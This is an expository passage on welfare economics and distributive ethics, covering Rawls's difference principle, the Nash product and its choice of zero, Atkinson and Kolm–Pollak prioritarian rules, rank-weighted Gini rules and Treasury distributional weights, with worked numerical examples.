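A rule can also favour the worse off without giving them absolute priority. *Rawls versus Bentham* shows that leximin can violate an axiom about pairs of transfers that permits some trade-offs, while the sum can violate an axiom of equity. Some rules satisfy both axioms. Someone who rejects the sum because it ignores distribution therefore need not adopt leximin, unless they also accept the axioms that exclude the rules in between.

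### Rawls's difference principle

Economists often describe maximin and leximin as Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, author of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls's difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they improve the situation of the least advantaged. D'Aspremont restates this in terms of welfare as the requirement that a list with a higher minimum is better. He presents leximin as Sen's way of completing the ranking when the minimums are equal, and adds that Rawls's theory seems rather opposed to a purely welfarist approach.

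Rawls compares people's shares of primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than their welfare. His difference principle applies to the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. *Two Interpretations of the Difference Principle* explains that it concerns inequalities attached to social roles and offices, which must be open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity. A separate principle protects equal liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. A hospital can't decide which of two patients to treat by applying the difference principle alone.

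In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insists that the maximin criterion of equity is very different from the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, which selects the option with the least bad worst outcome. Critics sometimes treat the criterion as that kind of extreme caution, but Rawls sets out to defend it on independent grounds. The theorem by Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos derives maximin from consistency with each person's worst case, so it doesn't capture Rawls's reasons.

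These differences weaken the absolute-priority objection without removing it. The least advantaged are a group, so the difference principle doesn't give Ana alone priority over a million others. But if one tax system gives that group slightly more primary goods than another and leaves everyone else with far less, the principle still favours the first.

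## The Nash product and the comparison of proportional gains

The Nash product multiplies people's welfare, measured from a fixed zero for each person. Unlike the sum, it does not require a common unit, and unlike leximin, it does not require comparing welfare levels. But its results depend heavily on where each person's zero lies.

### From bargaining to a social ranking

The rule comes from the theory of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash set out in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash considered two people who can cooperate in several ways, and asked how much each should expect to gain. He assumed both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. Their utilities come from preferences between lotteries, so each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. Nash fixed the zero by giving both people a utility of 0 if they don't cooperate,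 but left the units arbitrary.

In his main example, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money.

| Good | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat, and gets the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 20 − 8 = 12 and Jack gains 9 − 4 = 5, so the product of their gains is 60. Bill gives up the ball even though he values it more than Jack does. If he kept it, they would gain 14 and 4, which would raise the total from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56. Giving it up reduces Bill's gain by a seventh and increases Jack's by a quarter.

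If we multiply all of Jack's utilities by 10, the same trade still has the largest product. But maximizing the sum would now require Bill to hand over all five of his goods and get back at most the pen.

Nash derived the product from three conditions on the solution. No other available outcome may be better for both people. If the available outcomes are symmetric between the two people, the two must gain equally. If some outcomes are removed but the solution is still available, it must remain the solution.

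For the proof, we choose units so that the available outcome with the largest product gives gains of (1, 1). No available outcome can then have a total above 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that outcome and (1, 1) otherwise would have expected gains with a product above 1. We can therefore enclose all the available outcomes in a large square that is symmetric between the two people and contains no total above 2. If everything in the square were available, the first two conditions would select (1, 1). By the third condition, (1, 1) is also the solution to the original problem.

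This argument selects one outcome but doesn't rank the others. In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura turned Nash's idea into a social ranking for any number of people. They measured each person's gain from a state that is among the worst imaginable for everyone, and ranked options by the product of those gains.

The reference state also allows the product to escape Arrow's theorem. If we can shift and rescale each person's welfare separately, binary independence leaves only dictatorships. But a shift doesn't change the difference between Ana's welfare in x and her welfare in the reference state. If we let the ranking of two options also depend on the reference state, the shifts cancel and only the separate units remain arbitrary.

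### Why separate units lead to a product

Suppose a social welfare ordering of lists of positive numbers satisfies strong Pareto, continuity and the invariance condition for individual rescaling. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that it must rank lists by a weighted product,

u₁^λ₁ × u₂^λ₂ × … × uₙ^λₙ,

where each person's exponent λᵢ is positive. Anonymity makes the exponents equal, which gives the Nash product.

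The proof uses logarithms to turn this into the theorem on weighted sums. Here are the three options with logarithms to base 2.

| Option | Welfare | Logarithms | Sum of logarithms | Product of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 12) | (0, 3.58) | 3.58 | 12 |
| y | (3, 8) | (1.58, 3) | 4.58 | 24 |
| z | (4, 4) | (2, 2) | 4 | 16 |

We define a second ordering that ranks lists of logarithms as the first ranks the original lists. It covers all lists of real numbers, because every real number is the logarithm of exactly one positive number. It also satisfies strong Pareto and continuity, because the logarithm is increasing and continuous. Multiplying Ana's welfare by 10 adds 3.32 to each of her logarithms, so the second ordering must stay the same when a different constant is added to each person's logarithms. As we saw, an ordering with these properties ranks lists by a weighted sum with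 positive weights. A weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a weighted product, so the first ordering ranks lists by a weighted product.

With anonymity, we can also adapt Milnor's argument by dividing where he subtracts. The lists (2, 12) and (3, 8) both have a product of 24. Dividing Ana's numbers by 2 and Ben's by 8 gives (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 1), which tie by anonymity. This version needs only weak Pareto and doesn't need continuity.

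If we drop anonymity, the exponents can change the choice. With an exponent of 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben, the values of x, y and z are 12, 72 and 64, so y is still best. With an exponent of 3 for Ana, they are 12, 216 and 256, so z is best.

A mistake about Ana's unit changes a utilitarian sum just as an extra weight would, but it doesn't affect the product's ranking. Mistakenly squaring her numbers can change that ranking, because it distorts the ratios between them and so has the same effect as giving her an exponent of 2.

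### What the product still compares

When each person's welfare is measured in a separate unit, the only information left about a change in someone's welfare is its proportional size. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani give a one-line proof in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026). If a measure of Ana's move from y to z depends only on her welfare numbers, 3 and 4, and stays the same when we rescale them, we can divide both by 3 to get 1 and 4/3 without changing the measure, so it can depend only on their ratio.

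The Nash product treats equal proportional gains as equally important. A rise in Ana's welfare from 1 to 1.1 counts as much as a rise in Ben's from 12 to 13.2. Measurement does not require this, because the rescaling condition allows any positive exponents. Anonymity makes a ten per cent gain count equally for everyone. A defender of the product must therefore explain why equal proportional gains, measured from zero, matter equally, just as a defender of relative utilitarianism must explain why everyone's scale should have the same length.

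On a common scale, the product is a compromise between the sum and maximin, as people often describe it. Starting from (3, 8), a loss of 1 to Ben is worth accepting if Ana gains more than 0.43, so the rule favours the worse-off person, but within limits. If the units are separate, however, we can't say that Ana is the worse off of the two. Multiplying her numbers by 10 turns (3, 8) into (30, 8), and Ana must then gain more than 4.3 to justify the same loss to Ben, who now has the lower number. The rule makes the same choices as before, but we can no longer describe them as favouring the worse off. Anyone who values the product for its concern for the worse off is therefore relying on comparisons that its characterization does not use.

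### Choosing the zero

In the running example, moving one person's zero can lead to any of the three choices. Moving Ana's zero down by 10 adds 10 to all her numbers, because we now measure her welfare from a worse state.

| Ana's zero | Product for x | Product for y | Product for z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up by 2.5 | Ana is below zero | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 1.5 × 4 = 6 | z |
| Unchanged | 1 × 12 = 12 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 4 × 4 = 16 | y |
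| Down by 10 | 11 × 12 = 132 | 13 × 8 = 104 | 14 × 4 = 56 | x |

Lowering Ana's zero makes her proportional gain from x to y much smaller, while Ben still loses a third of his welfare. When her zero has moved down by 3, both products are 48, and lowering it further reverses the choice between x and y.

The status quo is an attractive zero because we can observe it. But d'Aspremont and Gevers note that the Nash rule, defined this way, can't rank options that leave anyone at or below the status quo. Sen's redistributive tax, for example, leaves the rich person below the status quo, so the rule can't rank it. The rule can only compare options that make everyone better off, even when the status quo is unjust.

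Nash set the zero point at the outcome if people fail to agree. This makes sense for predicting a bargain, since someone with a terrible fallback will accept poor terms, but it is much less attractive as a standard of fairness. Suppose Ana's fallback gets worse by 10 while x, y and z stay the same. This change makes the rule switch from y to x, the worst of the three options for her.

Kaneko and Nakamura's zero, a state that is terrible for everyone, avoids both problems, but we have to decide how terrible it is. Suppose we lower Ana's zero by a and Ben's by b. The product becomes

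(u_A + a)(u_B + b) = ab + b·u_A + a·u_B + u_A·u_B.

The first term is the same for every option, and when a and b are large the last term makes little difference. The ranking is then close to that of a weighted sum in which Ana's weight is b and Ben's is a, so the person with further to fall counts for less. If the worst state is 500 below the original zero for Ana and 3,000 below it for Ben, her gains count about six times as much as his, and the product ranks z first. If we swap the two depths, it ranks x first. Deciding how bad the worst state is for each person therefore has much the same effect as choosing a common unit, which the product was supposed to make unnecessary.

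Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, mention other possible zeros, such as an outside option or a minimum level of service. A minimum level suits a public service that guarantees one, since the provider has decided that nobody should fall below it. For a ranking of whole lives, perhaps the most natural zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. But some lives may be worse than that, and the product doesn't work with negative numbers.

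### When welfare can be zero or negative

Multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one, so the product gives (−2, −3) the same value as (2, 3). It also ranks (−2, −4) above (−2, −3), although Ben is worse off and Ana is no better off. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, asked whether some other continuous rule could do better if each person's welfare has a fixed zero and a separate unit. They identified all the continuous orderings that satisfy either version of the Pareto principle.

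| Permitted welfare numbers | With weak Pareto | With strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | Weighted products, where some people may have an exponent of 0 | Weighted products in which everyone has a positive exponent |
| Positive or zero | Weighted products, where some people may have an exponent of 0 | None |
| Any real number | Only dictatorships | None |

If zeros are allowed, the Nash ranking cannot satisfy both continuity and strong Pareto. With equal exponents, (t, 8) ties with (1.6t, 5) for every positive t, since both products are 8t. As t shrinks to zero, the two lists approach (0, 8) and (0, 5), so continuity requires these to tie as well. But strong Pareto ranks (0, 8) higher, because Ben is better off and Ana is equally well off. The same argument works for any positive exponents.

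We can satisfy strong Pareto by giving up continuity. For example, we could rank options first by how many people are above zero, and then by the product of those people's welfare. But this makes the exact position of zero even more important. The ordinary product already ranks (0.001, 0.001) above (0, 1000), so raising Ana just above zero justifies almost any loss to Ben.

If utilities can be negative, the result is dictatorship, as in Arrow's theorem, although the invariance condition is weaker. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel 2023) gives a simpler proof than the original. It first shows that all lists with the same pattern of positive and negative signs must compare with (0, 0) in the same way, because rescaling can turn any of them into any other while leaving (0, 0) unchanged. They can't all tie with (0, 0), because some are better for everyone than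 others.

Now suppose that a list is worse than (0, 0) whenever it puts one person above zero and the other below. The following steps lead to a contradiction.

1. (0, −1) is worse than (0.5, −0.5) by weak Pareto, so it is also worse than (0, 0). The same reasoning applies to any list with one zero and one negative number.
2. By continuity, lists close enough to (0, 0) are better than (0, −1). Suppose (−0.1, 0) is close enough.
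3. For the same reason, some list even closer to (0, 0), say (0, −0.01), is better than (−0.1, 0).
4. But multiplying Ben's numbers by 0.01 turns the comparison in step 2 into one between (−0.1, 0) and (0, −0.01), so (−0.1, 0) must be the better of these two.

At least one person, say Ana, must therefore win such conflicts. A list with her at 0.001 and Ben at minus a million is better than one with both at zero. Nebel then shows that Ana's welfare determines every other comparison too.

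Nebel points out that the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Louis Narens defend the view that welfare has a fixed zero for each person but no common unit. If they are right, and some lives fall below zero, every continuous ordering that respects weak Pareto has a dictator. A defender of the Nash product has to find a meaningful zero that nobody can fall below.

### Measuring the cost of selfish behaviour

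In some practical problems, such a zero is easier to find. Economists and computer scientists use the price of anarchy to measure how much a group loses when its members act selfishly. It is the highest social welfare the group could achieve, divided by its social welfare in the worst equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Most studies measure social welfare by the sum of payoffs.

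Shilov and colleagues object that the answer then depends on arbitrary units. Rescaling one player's payoffs doesn't change which outcomes are equilibria, but it can change the ratio of the sums. A game with the following payoffs reproduces the figures in their example.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | (3, 3) | (1, 4) |
| Player 1 defects | (4, 1) | (2, 2) |

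Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is (2, 2). The same reasoning holds if player 1's payoffs are tripled.

| Measure | Original payoffs | Player 1's payoffs tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum ÷ sum in equilibrium | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 | 13 ÷ 8 = 1.625 |
| Largest product ÷ product in equilibrium | 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 | 27 ÷ 12 = 2.25 |

The rescaling also changes which outcome has the largest sum, from mutual cooperation to the outcome in which player 1 exploits player 2, with payoffs of (12, 1). Mutual cooperation still has the largest product.

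The ratio of 2.25 comes from comparing the products themselves. If we instead take the square root of each product, which gives the geometric mean of the two payoffs, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but the ratio falls to 1.5. Shilov and colleagues use weighted geometric means in their general definition.

They also prove a limit on the loss in games where each player picks one resource and gets less from it the more crowded it is. If payoffs fall no faster than 1/load^p, the price of anarchy is at most 2^p. With p = 1, for example, selfish behaviour can at worst halve the geometric mean. Roughly, the limit holds because a player who switched to their resource in the best outcome would find it, on average, at most twice as crowded as in that outcome, and in equilibrium no player can gain by switching. The limit also holds for the long-run results of a common class of learning methods.

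The Nash product needs a zero point here too. In their 2025 paper on traffic, Shilov and colleagues use the cost at which a traveller would give up the journey, and measure how far each traveller's actual cost is below this limit. This can keep costs that are the same on every route from affecting the result. Suppose selfish drivers take 4 minutes on average to cross a network they could cross in 3. The ratio of these times is 1.33. If everyone also has to drive for 9 minutes to reach the network, the ratio falls to 13/12, or 1.08, although the routes they choose between are the same. Those 9 minutes cancel out when savings are measured from a limit that includes them.

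A toll on a congested road was tested in a small example with two travellers. A ratio closer to 1 means that selfish behaviour causes less loss.

| Toll | Sum | Nash product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.055 | 1.134 | 1.143 |
| 4 | 1.086 | 1.057 | 1.143 |

Having no toll is better according to the sum, the toll is better according to the product, and the two are equally good according to maximin. The three measures also ranked tolls differently in a simulation of 14,178 trips in Zurich by business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers. Raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 francs per kilometre made traffic substantially more efficient according to the sum, but not according to the other two. None of the tolls in the range tested was better than having no toll according to maximin.

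The Zurich results also depend on the cost at which people would stop travelling. The study sets this cost high because it assumes that travellers have no convenient alternative. As in the algebra above, a distant zero makes the product behave more like a weighted sum, and it moves the measured price of anarchy closer to 1. A planner who uses this measure no longer has to decide what an hour is worth to a commuter compared with a business traveller, but still has to estimate the cost at which each would stop travelling.

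## Rules that give extra weight to the worse off

The Nash product ranks lists of welfare numbers by the sum of their logarithms. When everyone's welfare is measured on a common scale, this favours the worse off, because an extra unit of welfare raises the logarithm less when welfare is already high. Other functions can replace the logarithm, and the faster a function levels off, the more priority it gives the worse off. Generalized utilitarianism is the family of rules that add up g(u), where g is an increasing function of each person's welfare u. With the right g, a gain to a worse-off person can count for more than an equal gain to a better-off person, but not infinitely more.

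### Why separability leads to a sum

A 1960 theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu implies that, for three or more people, a social welfare ordering satisfies strong Pareto, continuity, separability and anonymity exactly when it ranks lists by g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ) for some continuous, increasing g.

The values of g come from judgements about which changes in welfare are equally good. Suppose that raising Ana from 9 to 16 is as good as raising Ben from 1 to 4, and also as good as raising him from 4 to 9. We can say that Ben's two rises have the same value only if we would get the same answer by measuring them against a change in someone else's welfare. Suppose that raising Cal from 25 to 36 is also as good as Ben's first rise. The table, which lists Ana, Ben and Cal in that order, shows that Cal's rise must then be as good as Ben's second rise too.

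| Step | Tie | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (16, 1, 25) ∼ (9, 4, 25) | Ana's rise balances Ben's first rise |
| 2 | (9, 1, 36) ∼ (9, 4, 25) | Cal's rise balances Ben's first rise |
| 3 | (16, 1, 25) ∼ (9, 1, 36) | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | (16, 4, 25) ∼ (9, 4, 36) | Separability, since Ben is level in both lists |
| 5 | (16, 4, 25) ∼ (9, 9, 25) | Ana's rise balances Ben's second rise |
| 6 | (9, 4, 36) ∼ (9, 9, 25) | Steps 4 and 5 |

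We can therefore set g(1) = 1, g(4) = 2 and g(9) = 3. We can find values in between by judging smaller changes, and continuity determines the rest. These judgements fit the square root function, but different judgements would give a different function.

With only two people, there is no third person to compare them with. The rule that doubles the lower number and adds the higher one then satisfies all four axioms, but no function g reproduces its ranking.

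The Pigou–Dalton principle requires g to be concave, which means that an extra unit of welfare never adds more to the total at a higher level than at a lower one. If t units of welfare pass from Ben, at level b, to Ana, at a lower level a, Ana's gain adds g(a + t) − g(a) to the total and Ben's loss subtracts g(b) − g(b − t). The principle requires the amount added to be at least as large as the amount subtracted for every such transfer. If g is the square root, going from (3, 8) to (4, 7) adds 0.27 and subtracts 0.18.

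A straight line is concave, so the plain sum still qualifies. If every such transfer has to be an improvement, g must be strictly concave, and the rule is prioritarian. *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson, 2022) also describes a mixed case, where g is the square root up to a welfare of 16 and a straight line above it. This rule gives priority to the worse off among people below 16, but adds up welfare as a utilitarian would among people above 16, who already have enough.

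### How invariance fixes the function

Infinitely many functions are concave, and invariance conditions narrow the choice of g. The slope of g at a person's level is the weight given to a small gain for that person, and only the ratios between people's weights affect the ranking.

Suppose the ranking must stay the same when we multiply everyone's numbers by the same amount. The ratio between two people's weights can then depend only on the ratio between their levels. If a person at 1 counts four times as much as a person at 2, a person at 2 must count four times as much as a person at 4. The weight must therefore be u^(−δ) for some constant δ, which is 2 in this case. The functions with this slope are

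g(u) = u^(1−δ) / (1 − δ), or log u if δ = 1.

These are the Atkinson rules, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, who applied the same functions to incomes in 1970.

If the ranking must instead stay the same when we add the same amount to everyone's numbers, the ratio between two people's weights can depend only on the difference between their welfare levels. Each extra unit of welfare then reduces a person's weight by the same proportion. This gives the Kolm–Pollak rules, where g(u) = −e^(−γu). In the running example, with x = (1, 12), y = (3, 8) and z = (4, 4), x ranks highest when γ is 0.05, y when γ is 0.1, and z when γ is 1.

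No prioritarian rule satisfies both conditions. Suppose a person at 1 counts w times as much as a person at 2. Rescaling implies that a person at 2 counts w times as much as a person at 4. Shifting implies that a person at 2 counts w times as much as a person at 3, and a person at 3 counts w times as much as a person at 4. A person at 2 therefore counts w² times as much as a person at 4, so w = w², which makes w equal to 1. The same reasoning applies to any distance between levels and leaves only the plain sum, as in Maskin's theorem.

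The Atkinson formula also needs positive numbers. If we extend it below zero, the exponent must be the same on both sides of zero for the ranking to survive rescaling, so the square root becomes −√(−u) for negative u. This gives a rise from −9 to −8 much less weight than a rise from −1 to 0, which is the opposite of priority for the worse off. The Kolm–Pollak rules work for all numbers, but they need a meaningful unit. Whether the lack of a meaningful zero or unit would count against prioritarianism itself is a separate question.

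### Atkinson's parameter and his index

The parameter δ measures how strongly the rule favours the worse off. If Ana has half as much welfare as Ben, a small gain to her counts 2^δ times as much as the same gain to him. Her gain counts the same as his when δ is 0, twice as much when δ is 1, and eight times as much when δ is 3.

The sums of g(u) are hard to interpret, so Atkinson converted them into an equally distributed equivalent. This is the level which, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual list. For δ other than 1, it is

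e = [(u₁^(1−δ) + … + uₙ^(1−δ)) / n]^(1/(1−δ)),

and for δ = 1 it is the geometric mean. The option with the highest equivalent is best.

| Parameter | Equivalent for x | Equivalent for y | Equivalent for z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.50 | 5.50 | 4.00 | x |
| 1 | 3.46 | 4.90 | 4.00 | y |
| 3 | 1.41 | 3.97 | 4.00 | z |

The choice changes from x to y at a parameter of about 0.42, and from y to z at about 2.9. For any two lists that are not tied under leximin, a high enough parameter gives the same ranking as leximin.

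Atkinson's index of inequality is 1 − e/m, where m is the average. It is the share of the total we could give up without making things worse, if we divided the rest equally. With a parameter of 1, the index for y is 0.11, so an equal division of 89 per cent of its total would be just as good as y. With a parameter of 3, the index rises to 0.28. For z it is 0 whatever the parameter. The United Nations uses the index with a parameter of 1 in its inequality-adjusted Human Development Index.

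### The case for priority

The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the priority view in a 1991 lecture. He held that welfare has "diminishing marginal moral importance", a phrase quoted by Nebel and Stefánsson. He compared the worse off to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe than people lower down, but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a benefit to Ana matters more because her welfare is low, whether or not anyone else's is higher.

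This gives the view an advantage over the kind of egalitarianism that objects to inequality in itself. Such an egalitarian has to welcome Ben's fall from 9 to Ana's level of 4. A prioritarian does not, because Ben loses and nobody gains. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) lists immunity to this "levelling down" objection among the arguments that prioritarians offer.

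The advantage lies more in the reasons for a ranking than in the ranking itself. An Atkinson rule ranks options by m × (1 − index), which could also be described as average welfare marked down for inequality. Levelling Ben down to 4 removes the markdown but lowers the average by more, so with a parameter of 1 the equivalent falls from 6 to 4. An egalitarian who balances average welfare and equality in this way would rank every option as the prioritarian does.

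The legal scholar Matthew Adler bases the view on fairness instead. In his account, each person has a claim in favour of whichever option is better for them, and the claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they are. If one unit of welfare could go to either Ana or Ben, both stand to gain the same amount, but Ana's claim is stronger because she is worse off. This supports the Pigou–Dalton principle. Cal, who fares the same either way, has no claim, which supports separability.

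Adler's argument explains why these axioms belong together, but not how strong the priority should be. Parfit said we must simply use our judgement. If the priority has any limit, enough small gains to better-off people can outweigh a large gain to someone worse off. With a parameter of 1, for example, raising a million people from 100 to 101 counts as better than raising one person from 1 to 50. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* describes this as a standard criticism.

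### Low welfare and low income

Priority for people with low welfare is distinct from the fact that money is worth less to people who have more of it, though the two are easily confused. *Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq, 2021) separates them into two stages. A well-being measure first converts each person's circumstances into a number, and a separate rule then ranks the lists of numbers. A utilitarian can favour the poor at the first stage, but only a prioritarian gives them extra weight at the second.

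Suppose welfare is the square root of income. Ana earns £10,000 and Ben earns £40,000, so their welfare levels are 100 and 200. An extra pound raises Ana's welfare by twice as much as Ben's, so a utilitarian gives it twice the weight if it goes to Ana. A prioritarian with a parameter of 1 also gives a unit of Ana's welfare twice the weight of a unit of Ben's, because her welfare is half of his. An extra pound for Ana therefore gets four times the weight of an extra pound for Ben.

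Official weights in Britain rest on the first stage. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the guide that British officials use to assess spending proposals, gives this formula:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

Officials first adjust incomes for the size and make-up of households. A gain of £1,000 to a group with half the national median income then counts as about £2,460, and the same gain to a group with twice the median counts as about £410. Weighting is optional, and officials who use it must also show the unweighted figures.

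According to HM Treasury, the exponent is an estimate of the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when income rises by 1 per cent. The weights therefore depend on the comparison between rich and poor that Robbins rejected. They give no extra priority to people with low welfare, so a prioritarian who accepted the estimate would want weights that fall faster as income rises.

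The evidence doesn't fix the exponent precisely. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, put the plausible range at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25. Over that range, the weight for a group on half the median runs from 2 to 2.8. They recommended the same figure for discounting the future, where the Treasury had used 1 for a closely related quantity. They call the exponent in the welfare weights a measure of inequality aversion, although the Treasury justifies it by what money is worth to the recipient. A review of how people value income could not settle the exponent if it measured society's dislike of inequality.

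In the United States, similar weights lasted little more than a year. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. The revision let agencies use weights based on the marginal utility of income, as Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*. The revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024. The Office rescinded it in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

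### Whether priority makes sense for one person

The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2009 that the priority view ignores a difference between helping one person and choosing between people. Suppose Ana will develop either a severe illness, which would leave her welfare at 4, or a mild one, which would leave it at 16, with equal probability. She has to choose now between a treatment that would raise her welfare from 4 to 6 if the illness is severe and one that would raise it from 16 to 18 if it is mild.

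Each treatment gives her an expected welfare of 11. If the scale reflects how she reasonably weighs risks, she has no reason to prefer either, and a stranger choosing for her seems to have none either. But adding up square roots favours the treatment for the severe illness, which gives √6 + √16, or about 6.45, while the other gives √4 + √18, or about 6.24.

Suppose that Ana is certain to have the severe illness and Ben the mild one, and the stranger can treat only one of them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that the stranger should treat Ana. The square roots are the same as before, so the priority view can't explain why the cases differ. On their account, Ana has a complaint in the second case that she lacks in the first, because treating Ben would benefit someone better off at her expense.

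A prioritarian can accept the result for one person. Ana's reasons concern her own interests, while a stranger may have a moral reason to guard against the worse of her two possible lives. This is consistent but overrides Ana's own attitude to risk when nobody else is affected. Another reply is to apply g to each person's expected welfare, so that the rule is indifferent between Ana's treatments and still favours her over Ben. This fits the judgements in both cases but causes problems when risks fall on several people.

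The objection depends on uncertainty, because g(u) ranks one person's options exactly as u does when the results are known. The case weakens the claim that low welfare matters in itself, regardless of how anyone else fares, but it doesn't show that prioritarians rank known distributions wrongly.

### Weighting positions instead of levels

Someone who agrees with Otsuka and Voorhoeve that comparisons with other people matter has a reason to give up separability. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, recommends giving it up for another reason. Under full cardinal comparability, separability leaves little besides leximin and the sum, and Sakamoto regards leximin as too sensitive to distribution and the sum as not sensitive at all.

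The main alternative is to weight positions, as in the earlier rule with weights of 3, 2 and 1 from the worst off up. Weymark introduced the general form, the generalized Gini rule, in 1981. Its weights are positive and never increase from the worst-off position up. With two people, only the ratio between the weights matters. Ana is never better off than Ben in the running example, so the results match those from giving extra weight to Ana. Equal weights pick x, weights of 3 and 1 pick y, and weights of 5 and 1 pick z.

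The weights 3 and 1 are those of the ordinary Gini coefficient for two people. Dividing the weighted sum of 17 for y by 4 gives an equally distributed equivalent of 4.25. This equals the average of 5.5 multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, which is about 0.23.

Udo Ebert characterised these rules in 1988. Sakamoto lists the axioms as strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity, the Pigou–Dalton principle, full cardinal comparability and rank-separability. Rank-separability is a weaker form of separability. If the same position has the same number in both lists, changing that number in both must not affect the ranking, as long as the order of positions stays the same. For example, the ranking of (1, 12, 50) and (3, 8, 50) must not change if Cal moves from 50 to 60, because he is the best off throughout. It may still change if he moves from 50 to 5, as it did earlier, because that puts him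 in the middle.

If we drop continuity, the remaining rules divide the positions into groups. They compare weighted sums for the worst-off group first and use the next group only to break ties. Leximin is the extreme case, with one position in each group.

Rank-weighted sums respond to inequality but not to hardship. Suppose everyone in the example gains 100 units, so that the options are (101, 112), (103, 108) and (104, 104). The gaps are unchanged, so weights of 5 and 1 still pick z. An Atkinson rule with a parameter of 3 switches from z to x, because the proportional gap between Ana and Ben is now small and neither is badly off. Sakamoto proposes combining the two by applying position weights to g(u) instead of u. Such a rule can respond to both gaps and low levels, but it satisfies full comparability only if we let g change along with the measuring scale.

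### Whether modest priority turns into extreme priority

Nebel and Stefánsson show that prioritarians can't judge small and large cases separately, although Parfit's advice to use our judgement assumes that they can. Suppose Ann and Bob could both have a welfare of 50, or Ann could have 49.1 and Bob 51. The unequal option has a slightly higher total, but it seems reasonable to prefer the equal one. If we make the same choice at every level, so that a loss of 0.9 always outweighs a gain of 1, then a loss of 8 must outweigh a gain of any size. We would have to prefer a world where everyone has 1,000 to one where half the people have 992 and the other half a trillion.

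The argument adapts Matthew Rabin's 2000 result about people who refuse small gambles. It is easiest to follow if we assume that a loss of 0.5 always outweighs a gain of 1.

1. Starting from 101, the rise in g from 101 to 102 must be smaller than the rise from 100.5 to 101.
2. Because g is concave, the rise from 100.5 to 101 is at most half the rise from 100 to 101.
3. So each extra unit above 100 adds less than half as much as the unit before it. All the units above 100 together therefore add less than twice as much as the first one.
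4. The first unit adds less than the rise from 99.5 to 100, and twice that rise is at most the rise from 99 to 100.

A loss of 1 from a level of 100 therefore outweighs a gain of any size. If a unit is a year of very happy life, one person's loss of a year would outweigh any number of extra years for someone else.

The table gives some of Nebel and Stefánsson's results for other starting preferences.

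| Loss that always outweighs a gain of 1 | Loss that must then outweigh any gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 75 |

A prioritarian will probably reply that small differences stop mattering when everyone is very well off. But even if a loss of 0.75 outweighs a gain of 1 only at levels up to 100, we must still prefer having everyone at 75 to having half at 55 and half at 1.67 million.

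Atkinson rules avoid the premise in a different way, because they respond to proportions. Even with a parameter of 3, the rule ranks (49.1, 51) above (50, 50). Nebel and Stefánsson therefore restate the problem in percentages. If, at some level, we would refuse to let one person lose 0.5 per cent so that another could gain 1 per cent, then an Atkinson rule that matches this judgement implies that a 2 per cent loss outweighs any gain, however large.

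That result is less damaging than it looks, because the starting preference requires a parameter of about 96, whereas values from 0 to 3 cover all three choices in the running example. But a milder preference is still a problem. Refusing a loss of 0.95 per cent in return for a gain of 1 per cent requires a parameter of about 5.3, and at that value a loss of 20 per cent outweighs any gain.

Lowering the parameter removes the problem only at 1 or below. With a parameter of 3, (4, 4) is better than (2.8, G) for every G, so no gain to one person can make up for a 30 per cent loss to the other. With a parameter of 2, the same is true of a loss of half. With a parameter of 1 or less, g has no upper limit, so a large enough gain can make up for any loss that leaves a person above zero. A prioritarian can avoid the extreme results by staying in that range, but must then prefer y to z in the running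 example, and (49.1, 51) to (50, 50).

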